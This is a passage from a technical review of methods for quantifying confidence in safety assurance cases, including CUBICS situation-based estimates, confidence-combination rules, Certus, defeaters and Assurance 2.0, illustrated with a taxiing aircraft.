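That is nearly three times the pooled estimate and far outside its interval. More testing with the same mix of day and night would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Even if the mix never changed, the pooled 1.9% would not show that the night-time rate is more than five times as high.

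Cautious priors do not solve this problem. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Peter Popov that compared conservative Bayesian inference on pooled data with a model that treats a self-driving car's operating modes separately. The pooled results were not always more cautious.

### CUBICS

In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp keep a separate estimate for each set of conditions. They divide the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, into "situations". Combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. They assume the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation and hold a subjective opinion for each, which they update from counts as above. They then combine these opinions, weighted by how often each situation occurs, into one overall figure for the component.

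CUBICS uses fractional updating when the vehicle's situation is uncertain. If the vehicle assigns a probability of 0.8 to one situation and 0.2 to another, a single failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's.

This rule is simple, but it ignores the fact that a failure is evidence about which situation the detector was in. Suppose the detector fails 1% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the failure happened in the second situation is 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.71. CUBICS would still assign most of the failure to the first situation, and so underestimate the failure rate in the second.

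Herd and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, simulating 5,000 operating cycles across the eight situations with failure rates they had set themselves. The estimates started almost completely uncertain and moved towards the true rates, but remained more uncertain for situations that seldom came up. This is a reasonable check that the method works when its assumptions hold. However, the current situation was always known in the simulation, so each observation counted fully towards one situation and the test did not cover fractional updating.

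They then trained the object detector YOLOv12-Large on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images the detector found.

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
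| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled detection rate of 0.653 describes clear days fairly well but foggy dawns very poorly. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy result mainly as a reason to collect more data or keep the vehicle out of such conditions. The evidence already supports a somewhat stronger conclusion. With a flat prior, the data on 22 people in foggy dawns give a detection rate between about 0.10 and 0.44, well below the pooled rate. The main reservation is that the 22 may come from only a few images, in which case they are not independent trials.

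Weighting the situations by their frequency gave an overall expected detection rate of 0.6532, the same as pooling, because the frequencies came from the same images. The two rates would differ if the vehicle met a different mix of situations in service, as with the taxi, but the study did not test this.

The uncertainty did change. It was about 21 times the pooled value for people and between 15 and 25 times for the four classes reported. Herd and colleagues consider the larger figure more honest and call it calibrated, but they do not check it against new data. An ordinary Bayesian calculation on the same counts would give almost the same spread as pooling, because the situations only divide the same people into groups. Much of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the rule that subjective logic uses to combine opinions. The separate rows of the table are a better reason to use the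 method than the larger uncertainty.

**Mislabelled conditions.** The researchers also moved up to half of the clear-daytime evidence into other situations, to imitate a system that misjudges the weather. They conclude that this mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not produce falsely precise figures, but their formulas suggest otherwise where data are scarce. Moving just 1% of the clear-daytime people, about 42, into the foggy group would make the situation that most needs a warning look safer and better known. Its expected detection rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

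CUBICS never discounts old observations, so its figures can lag behind a detector whose performance has drifted. It also counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions make 1,024 situations, many of which will have little or no data.

This last problem is severe for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below the same limit p in every situation, without relying on the prior, an assessor needs about 3 ÷ p failure-free trials in each one. Eight situations need eight times as much testing as one, and more if some of them seldom occur. The assessor can instead borrow evidence from similar situations, but then has to argue that they are similar.

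## Combining confidence from the evidence up to the top claim

Once each sub-claim has a confidence figure, an assessor still needs a method for combining these figures into one for the top claim. In the toy argument for the taxiing aircraft, the claim that the aircraft stays close enough to the centreline (G1) depends on both accurate estimates from the network (G2) and a controller that steers well using them (G3). If an assessor's confidence is 0.95 in G2 and 0.90 in G3 (both invented figures), the methods below give a confidence in G1 of about 0.80 to 0.93. The results differ mainly because the methods treat the remaining doubt differently.

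### Rules that need only arithmetic

If G2 and G3 are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidence in each to get 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Independence means that learning the network is accurate would not change the assessor's belief about the controller.

An assessor who cannot justify independence can instead add the doubts in the two sub-claims, 0.05 and 0.10. The probability that at least one sub-claim is false is then at most 0.15, however the two are related, so the probability that both are true is at least 0.85.

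A third rule takes the minimum, 0.90. This is an upper bound, because the probability that both claims are true cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. The true value equals 0.90 only if G2 holds whenever G3 does.

The choice of rule hardly matters with two sub-claims, but it matters more as the number grows. If ten sub-claims are each believed at 0.95, multiplying the confidences gives about 0.60, subtracting the summed doubts from 1 gives 0.50, and taking the minimum gives 0.95. The minimum stays at 0.95 however many more sub-claims are added at that confidence.

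These figures are for the sub-claims, and they apply to G1 only if G2 and G3 together guarantee it. A strong gust might push the aircraft off its line even if both are true. If the assessor puts the doubt about the step from G2 and G3 to G1 at 0.05, adding it to the other two doubts reduces the lower limit for G1 to 0.80. Multiplying the three confidences instead gives 0.81.

Independence matters far more when either of two claims is enough than when both are needed. Suppose G1 needed only one of two safeguards to work, and the assessor's confidence in them was 0.95 and 0.90. If they are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.995. Without independence, the assessor can only rely on the larger figure, 0.95. Assuming independence therefore cuts the doubt tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, whereas when both claims are needed it only raises the result from 0.85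 to 0.855.

Adding the doubts is a good default for a short argument, since it needs one figure per claim and one per step. It becomes useless for long arguments, because twenty doubts of 0.05 add up to 1, which leaves no confidence in the top claim.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each step has a table of conditional probabilities that gives the belief in the parent claim for every combination of true and false children. A parent with ten children needs 1,024 rows, which is impractical to fill in by hand. Hobbs and Lloyd, whose method Diemert describes in detail, generate the table from a few parameters.

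The user first chooses how the children support the parent. Noisy-AND is for a parent that depends on its children jointly, and noisy-OR is for children that offer alternative support. Each child then gets a link weight, w. Under noisy-AND, w is the drop in belief if that child alone is false. The step also gets a leakage, k, the belief that the parent is false even if every child is true. The belief in the parent for one row of a noisy-AND table is

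(1 − k) × the product of (1 − w) over the false children

Diemert's example is a forecast that the temperature will drop below freezing overnight. Historical records support it with a weight of 0.3 and a belief of 0.7, and a predictive model supports it with a weight of 0.8 and a belief of 0.9. The leakage is 0.2.

| Records | Model | Probability of this row | Belief in the forecast | Contribution |
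|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.504 |
| False | True | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.151 |
| True | False | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| False | False | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

The contributions add up to 0.67. Even perfect records and a perfect model would give only 0.80, because of the leakage.

G1 needs both of its sub-claims, so each weight must be 1. With no leakage, the network returns 0.855, the ordinary product. A leakage of 0.05 for the gust lowers this to 0.81.

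Under noisy-OR, the weight w is the belief that one true child would make the parent true by itself, and the leakage k is the belief that the parent is true when every child is false. The formula for a row becomes 1 − (1 − k) × the product of (1 − w) over the true children. With full weights and no leakage, two alternatives at 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.995, as before.

For the toy argument, a user must supply six inputs: a belief for each sub-claim, a weight for each, the leakage, and the choice between AND and OR. The weights are the hardest to supply because their meaning changes with that choice. For an AND step, Hobbs suggests asking how far belief in the parent claim would fall if one sub-claim were false and everything else were perfect.

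Poorly chosen default weights can make the calculated confidence too high. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) considers a hypothetical tool that, to help users, divides the weight equally among a claim's children. Giving each of G1's two children a weight of 0.5 produces a belief of 0.93 in G1. This is higher than the belief in G3, which is impossible because G1 needs G3 to be true. Equal weights imply that G1 would probably still hold if either sub-claim failed, which no one had stated.

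Denney, Pai and Habli had earlier given each claim a probability distribution over five levels, from very low to very high, instead of a single number. A distribution shows whether an assessor firmly believes "medium" or is torn between "low" and "high". Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, criticise one approach of this kind because it has no rules for turning a GSN diagram into a network and does not justify its formulas. Their model defines confidence with belief functions, which are covered under the next method, and uses a network only to pass that confidence up the argument.

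Hobbs and Lloyd's formula multiplies the probabilities of the child claims, which treats them as independent. A Bayesian network can represent dependence between two claims if its author adds a node for what they share. It is therefore the best choice for an argument with known common causes, provided someone can supply the conditional probabilities.

### Dempster-Shafer methods: a verdict and the confidence in it

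An assessor might give the controller a 0.5 chance of coping with a crosswind because nobody has tested it in one, and another would give the same number after watching it fail in half of its crosswind runs. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, separates the two cases by letting people leave part of their belief unassigned. It uses the same split into belief, disbelief and uncertainty as a subjective opinion, but has no base rate.

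Few engineers want to fill in such a split directly. Wang and colleagues, in *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, ask experts for a decision on each lowest-level claim and for their confidence in that decision, and convert the answers. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, refine this approach. Their experts choose from five levels on each scale, and the two scales relate to the split as follows:

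- Decision = belief + half of the uncertainty
- Confidence = belief + disbelief

An expert with no confidence must choose the middle of the decision scale, so they cannot answer "fully acceptable."

With this method, the assessor of the taxiing aircraft must explain what the missing 0.05 and 0.10 represent. For a parent that needs both children, the conjunctive rule multiplies the beliefs and combines the disbeliefs as the probability that at least one child is false. If the missing amounts represent gaps in the evidence, G1 gets a belief of 0.855 and an uncertainty of 0.145, so the decision is 0.93 and the confidence is 0.855. If they represent evidence that something is wrong, the belief is still 0.855 but the remaining 0.145 is disbelief, so the decision is 0.855 and the confidence is 1.

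A project manager could order more testing to resolve the gaps, but would need to have the aircraft repaired if there were evidence of a fault. A plain product of 0.855 does not distinguish between these two results.

Idmessaoud and colleagues also describe rules for a single premise, for alternatives and for a hybrid case, in which each premise gives some support and both together give more. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a summary of this research by LAAS, the French laboratory behind it, explains that one aggregation rule is not enough because premises for the same statement may be complementary or redundant. At full strength, the hybrid rule assigns disbelief only if both premises fail. If the doubts about G2 and G3 are treated as disbelief, the rule would give a decision of 0.925, which is too high for a claim that needs both premises. The rule is much better suited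 to combining two different kinds of test of the same claim.

This method needs many inputs. Each premise needs a figure for how far its truth supports the conclusion and another for how far its falsity undermines it, and the step as a whole needs the same pair. With the choice of rule and two judgements per sub-claim, the toy argument needs eleven inputs. Converting words into numbers is also difficult. Cyra and Górski, who were the first to apply the theory to assurance cases, surveyed people about such scales and found that the levels were unevenly spaced.

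The formulas use multiplication, so they also treat the premises as independent. The method is worth considering when the main problem is missing evidence rather than bad evidence. Idmessaoud and colleagues also offer a purely qualitative version for experts who cannot justify numerical values.

### Subjective logic

The semantics that Herd and colleagues published in May 2026 keeps the three-way split and adds the base rate. It assigns an operator to each kind of step in a GSN diagram: conjunction for sub-claims that must all hold, disjunction for alternatives, and fusion for several sources of evidence about one claim.

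For two opinions with base rates of one half, conjunction gives

belief = b₂b₃ + (b₂u₃ + u₂b₃) ÷ 3

where b and u are the belief and uncertainty for G2 and G3. If the assessor's doubts are pure uncertainty, this is 0.855 + (0.095 + 0.045) ÷ 3, or about 0.90. The remaining 0.10 is uncertainty.

The belief in G1 is higher than the product of the beliefs in G2 and G3 because of the base rates. A base rate of one half counts half of each claim's uncertainty in its favour, so the expected probabilities of G2 and G3 are 0.975 and 0.95. The operator sets the expected probability of the conjunction to their product, 0.926, but gives it a base rate of only one quarter, which shifts some of the uncertainty into belief. With base rates of zero, the belief in G1 would be 0.855.

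The gap widens in larger arguments. Ten sub-claims, each with a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, give a combined belief of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the plain product. The base rate for a yes-or-no claim is usually set to one half, but that is hard to defend as the starting probability that an untested safety claim is true. A lower base rate would be more cautious.

Conjunction only establishes an opinion on whether G2 and G3 are both true. A further operation, conditional deduction, carries this opinion to G1. It uses the two opinions that every step requires, one for true premises and one for false ones. Without any uncertainty, the operation is the familiar rule

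P(G1) = P(both) × P(G1 if both) + P(not both) × P(G1 if not both)

An author can leave a doubtful step unexamined in a GSN diagram, but has to assign it an opinion when combining confidence. Suppose the assessor gives the step a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and treats G1 as false if either premise fails. The belief in G1 then drops from 0.90 to 0.86, and the uncertainty rises to 0.14.

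Setting the second opinion to full disbelief is cautious, since an aircraft with a poor network could still stay on its line by luck. Herd and colleagues do this too throughout their worked assessment, and they give every step the same 0.95 and 0.05. Their argument has a top goal with two sub-goals that must both hold. One sub-goal rests on two redundant lines of support, one of which is still undeveloped. The other sub-goal rests on two alternative safety measures.

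They ran the assessment with three sets of evidence:

| Evidence | Belief in top goal | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Full belief in every item | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Mixed: beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even with perfect evidence, the top goal falls 0.14 short of full confidence because of uncertainty in the reasoning steps. That is more than half of the 0.26 shortfall in the mixed case, so a team with these results might do better to justify its reasoning than to run more tests. Because the inputs are invented, the example shows how the calculation works but cannot show that its answers are right.

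The mixed case also shows how an alternative can mask weak evidence. The least convincing evidence has a disbelief of 0.3 and supports one of the two safety measures. The other measure has better evidence, so the sub-goal above them has a disbelief of only 0.05. This is reasonable if the two measures can fail separately.

Conjunction, disjunction and the standard form of fusion all require independent evidence, by which Herd and colleagues mean that the opinions rest on separate bodies of information. They admit that this assumption often fails in practice, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset or AI model. The method is most useful when many of the opinions already come from counts and the team is willing to argue about each step. It is a poor choice if nobody can say where the base rates come from.

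### Two reports from one simulator

Suppose the 0.90 for G3 comes from a simulation report, and the remaining 0.10 is uncertainty. With the usual prior weight of 2, this opinion is equivalent to 18 successful runs and no failures. A second team then submits another report with the same opinion.

Cumulative fusion, the operator for independent evidence, adds the two teams' success counts. Thirty-six successes give a belief of 36 ÷ 38, or 0.947, and the uncertainty falls by nearly half, to 0.053. This increase in belief is justified if the second team tested 18 new situations in a trustworthy simulator. If it ran the same 18 scenarios in the same simulator, its results add no evidence about the aircraft, and the belief should stay at 0.90. Cumulative fusion would still count the repeated results as new evidence, and fusing ten copies of the report would raise the belief to 0.99.

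Dempster's rule, the standard way to merge two sources in Dempster-Shafer theory, and noisy-OR with full weights lead to the same error after fewer reports. Both give 0.99 after just two, because they multiply the doubts, 0.10 × 0.10. That treats the reports as independent, but both teams used the same simulator, so if it is wrong, it is wrong for both.

Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion for dependent evidence. Here it gives the right answer, 0.90, because the second report is a complete duplicate. However, averaging in a source with no evidence either way lowers the belief, even though a lack of evidence doesn't count against a claim. Weighted fusion avoids this by giving less certain sources less influence.

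Most real reports share only some of their weaknesses. A better remedy is to state the shared part as a separate claim. Suppose the assessor has 0.92 confidence that the simulator reproduces the aircraft's steering faithfully. If it does, each report independently has a 0.98 probability of being sound, and if it doesn't, both are worthless. One report then supports G3 at 0.92 × 0.98 = 0.90. Two reports support it at 0.92 × (1 − 0.02²), which is still only 0.92.

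Further reports, however many, cannot raise the figure above 0.92. Raising it further requires comparing the simulator with the real aircraft, which an experienced engineer would also ask for. One extra node in a Bayesian network, or one extra goal in an ordinary GSN diagram, can represent this.

Shared evidence has the opposite effect on claims that must both hold. All the taxiing experiments took place in one flight simulator, so G2 and G3 could both fail for the same reason. If 0.04 of the doubt about each comes from that simulator, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90 ÷ 0.96, or 0.89. Assuming independence gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, which is too low. Treating shared evidence as independent is therefore cautious when an argument splits a claim into necessary parts, but dangerous when it combines several sources of support for a single claim. An assessor with little time to check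 independence should start with the fusion and OR steps.

### Certus: confidence in words

Diemert and Weber (2025) motivate Certus, a small programming language for assurance cases, with the complaint that people can't say why a confidence of 0.93 is acceptable and 0.92 is not. Users describe their beliefs in words and write the rule that combines them at each step.

The version in Diemert's dissertation has nine levels: reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. They lie on a scale from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (complete uncertainty) to +1 (certainly true). Every level except the two ends is a fuzzy set, so a value can belong to it partly. Values from 0.5 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and membership falls to zero at 0.4 and 0.9. "Very high" begins at 0.7 and reaches full membership at 0.8. A value of 0.75 is fully "high" and half "very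 high", which is roughly how people use such words.

In his comparisons, Diemert pairs "very high" with a probability of 0.9 and "uncertain" with 0.5, although the scale is not a probability scale. On that basis, G2 and G3 are both "very high", and the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 is lost. Taking the minimum gives "very high" for G1.

A user can also write a list of cases, and the software applies the first one that matches. Diemert's example is an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The top claim is that the system does not make the car less safe while the system is switched off. One sub-claim is that the system requests no braking or engine torque in that state, and the other is that it has no other way to affect the car. If belief in the second sub-claim is at least high, Diemert's rule in effect uses the belief in the first. Otherwise,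 it uses the lower of the two.

A failure analysis of a hardware interlock and an inspection of the source code support the first sub-claim. Diemert rates the analysis "certain" but caps its contribution at "high", since an analysis alone cannot prove that the interlock works. He rates the inspection "very high" and caps it at "low". A built-in rule called FUSE converts the capped levels to whole numbers from −4 to +4, averages them and rounds towards zero. "High" is 2 and "low" is 1, so the average of 1.5 becomes 1, or "low". The second sub-claim is only "skeptical", because nobody has ruled out unintended electronic pathways. The top claim is therefore also "skeptical".

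A reviewer can read this rule without any mathematics, and none of the numerical methods above can easily express a condition like the one it contains. The reviewer can also see that the rule would make the top claim "certain" if the first sub-claim were "certain" and the second only "high". That result is questionable, and the author would have to explain why the doubt about other pathways no longer counts.

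FUSE would be a mistake for G1. If the network were certainly accurate and the controller certainly faulty, FUSE would average +4 and −4 and return "uncertain", even though the aircraft would be sure to leave its line. FUSE suits pieces of evidence that complement each other, and the minimum is better for parts the claim needs.

Taking the minimum has its own weakness, since ten sub-claims rated "very high" still give a top claim rated "very high". Diemert counts this as an advantage, because strong evidence stays strong however the author divides the argument. That is fair if the ten sub-claims are one claim split into parts. But if each could be false independently with a probability of 0.05, the chance that at least one is false is about 40%, and the top claim's rating does not reflect this.

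In 2025, Diemert and Weber compared Certus with a Bayesian network on a version of the cruise control argument. The network gave 0.39, which they judged consistent with the Certus result, though perhaps a little low. This agreement is weak support for Certus because they translated the network's inputs into words and then wrote the rules themselves.

Certus makes no assumption about dependence, so the author has to consider it and build it into each rule. The language suits expert judgements expressed in words and argument steps that have conditions attached. For claims with failure counts, converting a measured probability into one of nine words loses information.

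### The toy argument under each rule

The table assumes that the step to G1 is certain. The Dempster-Shafer and subjective logic rows treat all doubt as missing evidence, and the base rates for subjective logic are one half.

| Rule | G2 at 0.95 and G3 at 0.90 | Ten sub-claims at 0.95 | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the doubts | 0.85 | 0.50 | Safe under any dependence |
| Product, or noisy-AND with full weights | 0.855 | 0.60 | Assumes independence |
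| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | A ceiling under any dependence |
| Dempster-Shafer, conjunctive rule | Decision 0.93, confidence 0.855 | Decision 0.80, confidence 0.60 | Assumes independence |
| Subjective logic, conjunction | Belief 0.90, uncertainty 0.10 | Belief 0.78, uncertainty 0.22 | Assumes independence |
| Certus, minimum | Very high | Very high | Left to the author |

Whether an aircraft meets a confidence threshold can depend on the rule used to combine confidence. If a safety board required "at least 0.90" for G1, the aircraft would pass under subjective logic but fail under the product, given the same evidence and judgements. The board should therefore fix the rule, the base rates and the treatment of doubt before anyone calculates a result. Otherwise, a team that misses the target could change the method to reach it without improving the aircraft.

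### Combining without numbers

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. Hafver and colleagues argue that a number does not show how much its author knew, and that this information is lost as the number moves up the argument. A claim may be labelled true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, meaning that the evidence points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods are sound. Without such knowledge, a team may still assume a claim is true if the team can enforce it or detect when it stops being true.

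Their main contribution is a rule for the reasoning step. The conclusion takes the value of the sub-claims if the justification for the step is true, but is uncertain if the justification is false or uncertain, regardless of the sub-claims' values. G1 would therefore be uncertain as long as the question of the gust remained unresolved, even with perfect evidence for G2 and G3.

They apply the rule to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool found cracks about as often as experts did in the same images. But experts may find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, and nobody had established whether they do. The claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is therefore uncertain, although the test results were clear. Multiplying high probabilities together could easily have hidden this uncertainty.

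Hafver and colleagues also show what a numerical version of their rule would look like. If A is the probability of the sub-claims and B that of the justification, the conclusion gets

A × B + 0.5 × (1 − B)

For the taxiing aircraft, with A = 0.855 and B = 0.95, this formula gives 0.84, compared with 0.81 from noisy-AND with the same doubt about the step. The results differ because leakage treats G1 as false if the step is invalid, whereas this formula gives G1 a 0.5 probability of being true in that case. They advise against using the formula because its output suggests more precision than the underlying knowledge supports.

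They would reject any argument with remaining uncertainty, which is a hard standard for a neural network on an open airfield to meet. The labels show a team where to keep working, but not how much each uncertain claim matters. Even a rough probability model can help rank the claims by importance.

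## Recording doubts and counter-evidence before relying on a number

The doubt about a gust of wind lowered the figure for the taxiing aircraft only because somebody had thought of it. No rule for combining confidence can account for a doubt that nobody entered. Authors can record doubts in the case as defeaters, next to what they challenge. Reviewers can then see which doubts the team considered, how it answered them and which are still open.

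### Three targets

A defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The toy argument for the taxiing aircraft offers an example of each:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim is false. "Unless the aircraft strays at an intersection with no centreline" challenges G1.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust evidence. "But the test images came from an older camera" challenges Sn1.
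- An undercutting defeater gives a reason why a conclusion might not follow. "Unless a strong gust pushes the aircraft off its line" challenges the step from G2 and G3 to G1.

The division matches one in argumentation theory, where Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* distinguishes attacks on a conclusion, a premise and an inference. Usage varies, however, and *Assurance 2.0*, for example, applies "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak for the confidence required.

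Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, explain the three types of defeater with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a young bird of a flying species, it may or may not be able to fly. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false, but the conclusion is still true because bats can fly. Losing the evidence for a claim is therefore different from learning that the claim is false, and a method that attaches numbers to defeaters needs to distinguish the two.

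### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and his co-authors built a theory of confidence, now called eliminative argumentation, on defeaters. They took the idea from Francis Bacon and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In their view, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a specific reason for doubt.

In one worked example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The claim would be contradicted if experts spotted an ambiguity in the design, or if users made errors because they misread a key. The team has a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors, but both raise further doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials may have been too few, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical.

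These six specific doubts replace the two general ones, so only the six are counted. In the example, the team has eliminated four of them and still has doubts about the users and the conditions. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. They stress that it is not a fraction, so it does not mean that the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true.

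Two teams could each report 8|10 for the taxiing aircraft even though their remaining doubts differ in importance. One team still has to correct a misprint in a test report and remove a duplicate image. The other has not checked whether the aircraft can cross an unmarked intersection or steer when shadows hide the line, and either of these doubts could be enough to invalidate the claim.

The count also depends on how the author words the doubts. Splitting one of the four eliminated keypad doubts into three would change 4|6 to 6|8 without any new evidence. A team that searches harder and finds two additional serious problems would look worse for reporting them, because its count would go from 8|10 to 8|12.

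Diemert reports Patrick Graydon's mathematical objection that Baconian probabilities can only rank, so the distance between two ranks has no meaning and nobody can add or multiply them to carry confidence up an argument. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* nevertheless describes a software tool that converts counts of ruled-out defeaters into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, using a method by Duan and colleagues. In its example, 15 of 29 defeaters are ruled out. The usual formula for counts, with a prior weight of 2, would turn the 14 open doubts into a disbelief of 0.45. This would treat doubts that nobody has examined as failed tests, when the evidence is only missing.

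Goodenough and his co-authors concede much of this. They call the denominator "not so interesting" and care mainly about the doubts that remain, because a team can decide to work on those. A list of the open doubts is more useful for that decision than the count.

### Finding doubts and recording them

Diemert interviewed 19 people who write assurance cases and found that only review was more common than defeaters as a way of gaining confidence. The interviewees also said that nobody has a clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts. Goodenough and his co-authors stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible, which leaves the decision with the people whose blind spots the search is meant to expose.

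*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly warns that assurance cases often contain unstated assumptions, and that without a systematic search, confirmation bias and uneven expertise can make the analysis superficial. Some researchers now use generative AI to suggest defeaters. In a test by Viger and colleagues, which Diemert cites, about a quarter of the suggestions were useful challenges to real cases. That is a reasonable yield for brainstorming, because the only harm from a bad suggestion is the time spent dismissing it, but the figure doesn't show how many important doubts the model missed.

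The opposite danger is a long list of easy doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and under eliminative argumentation an author could turn 8|10 into 18|20 by adding and answering ten easy objections. As a remedy, the paper proposes a standard record of each defeater's severity, impact and assumptions, and the reason for including or dismissing it. The reason for dismissal is probably the most valuable entry, because a reviewer can reopen the doubt if that reason stops being true. For example, if a team dismisses the doubt about the older camera because "both cameras have the same lens", a reviewer should reopen it if one of the lenses changes.

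### Assurance 2.0: soundness before probability

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework, puts the argument and its defeaters before any probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case's logical soundness, probabilistic confidence, defeaters and residual risks. Their goal is an "indefeasible" case, which Rushby defines as one whose authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment.

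Soundness requires every step to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims are enough to imply the claim above them. To make this easier to check, authors may use only five kinds of step:

- decomposition, which splits a claim into parts
- substitution, which replaces a claim with another that implies it
- concretion, which makes a vague claim precise
- calculation, which derives one value from others
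- evidence incorporation, which ties a claim to evidence

No step may have an unresolved defeater, and experts must judge each step justified and the evidence credible.

The toy argument fails this test because of the gust. Its author could repair it by adding a sub-claim, such as "The aircraft taxis only in winds that the controller can handle". The doubt about the inference then becomes a claim that wind records and operating rules can support or contradict. Rushby does the same in *Indefeasible Assurance* when he supports a list of hazards with evidence of a diligent search, and he says "it is not a trick". Such evidence is still weaker than evidence that the search found every hazard.

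Some defeaters will remain unanswered despite every attempt. Those writing the assurance case can mark such a defeater as a residual doubt and rate its criticality on a qualitative scale. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept only residual doubts in the lower categories. Probabilities come after this step because, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains, any probability attached to the claims above a defeater is meaningless while that defeater remains open.

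This order makes practical sense, because multiplying the figures for G2 and G3 is pointless if the step to G1 does not hold. Indefeasibility is harder to accept as a standard for a dynamic assurance case, whose owners keep collecting data because new information might change their assessment. For a neural network on an open airfield, indefeasibility works better as a goal than as a requirement, because no one could confirm that it had been met.

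### Confirmation measures

Even in a sound argument, a piece of evidence may do little to support its claim. For example, a test may be so easy that a bad system would also pass it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use a confirmation measure to quantify how much better the evidence fits the claim than its denial.

Philosophers have proposed several formulas. One of them, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

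(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result runs from −1, when the evidence rules the claim out, through 0, when it makes no difference, to +1, when it rules out the denial.

Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the taxiing aircraft's network is accurate enough, and can choose between two tests. The probabilities of passing are invented.

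| Test passed | Probability if accurate | Probability if not | Confirmation | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from one sunny afternoon | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Images with shadows and overcast skies | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of the final belief of 0.91 was there before the test with the sunny images. The low confirmation of 0.09 shows how little the images added, which a reader who saw only the final belief could miss. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such measures as an antidote to confirmation bias. The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying would also have scored poorly, because aircraft with the dangerous pipework had flown for that long.

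A claim can be improbable even when the evidence for it scores highly. If the assessor's initial belief in the network had been 0.01, passing the harder test would have raised that belief only to 0.08. The score describes the evidence, so the assessor still needs a prior and Bayes' rule to find the claim's probability.

One input to the measure, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, is hard to estimate because a network can be inaccurate in many ways. It might fail in shadow, at dusk or only on worn paint, and each fault would give it a different chance of passing. *Assurance 2.0* allows people to assess the measure informally, and an assessor gains much of the benefit just by asking how a bad network could have passed. Each answer is a possible defeater. The manifesto compares defeaters to the hazards of a physical system, which engineers also have to search for.

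### Turning belief into uncertainty or disbelief

In a purely qualitative case, a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Many doubts are neither certain nor baseless, so several researchers have tried to give them a graded effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has the assessor treat undercutting defeaters as an additional amount of doubt in the claim. This method is simple, but a single amount doesn't show whether the defeaters only weaken the support for the claim or give reason to think it false.

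*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) treats a defeater as an opinion that challenges another opinion, and provides two operators for this. A sceptical challenger moves belief in the target to uncertainty, while a refuting challenger moves it to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. In both cases, the more strongly the assessor believes the defeater, the more belief it moves.

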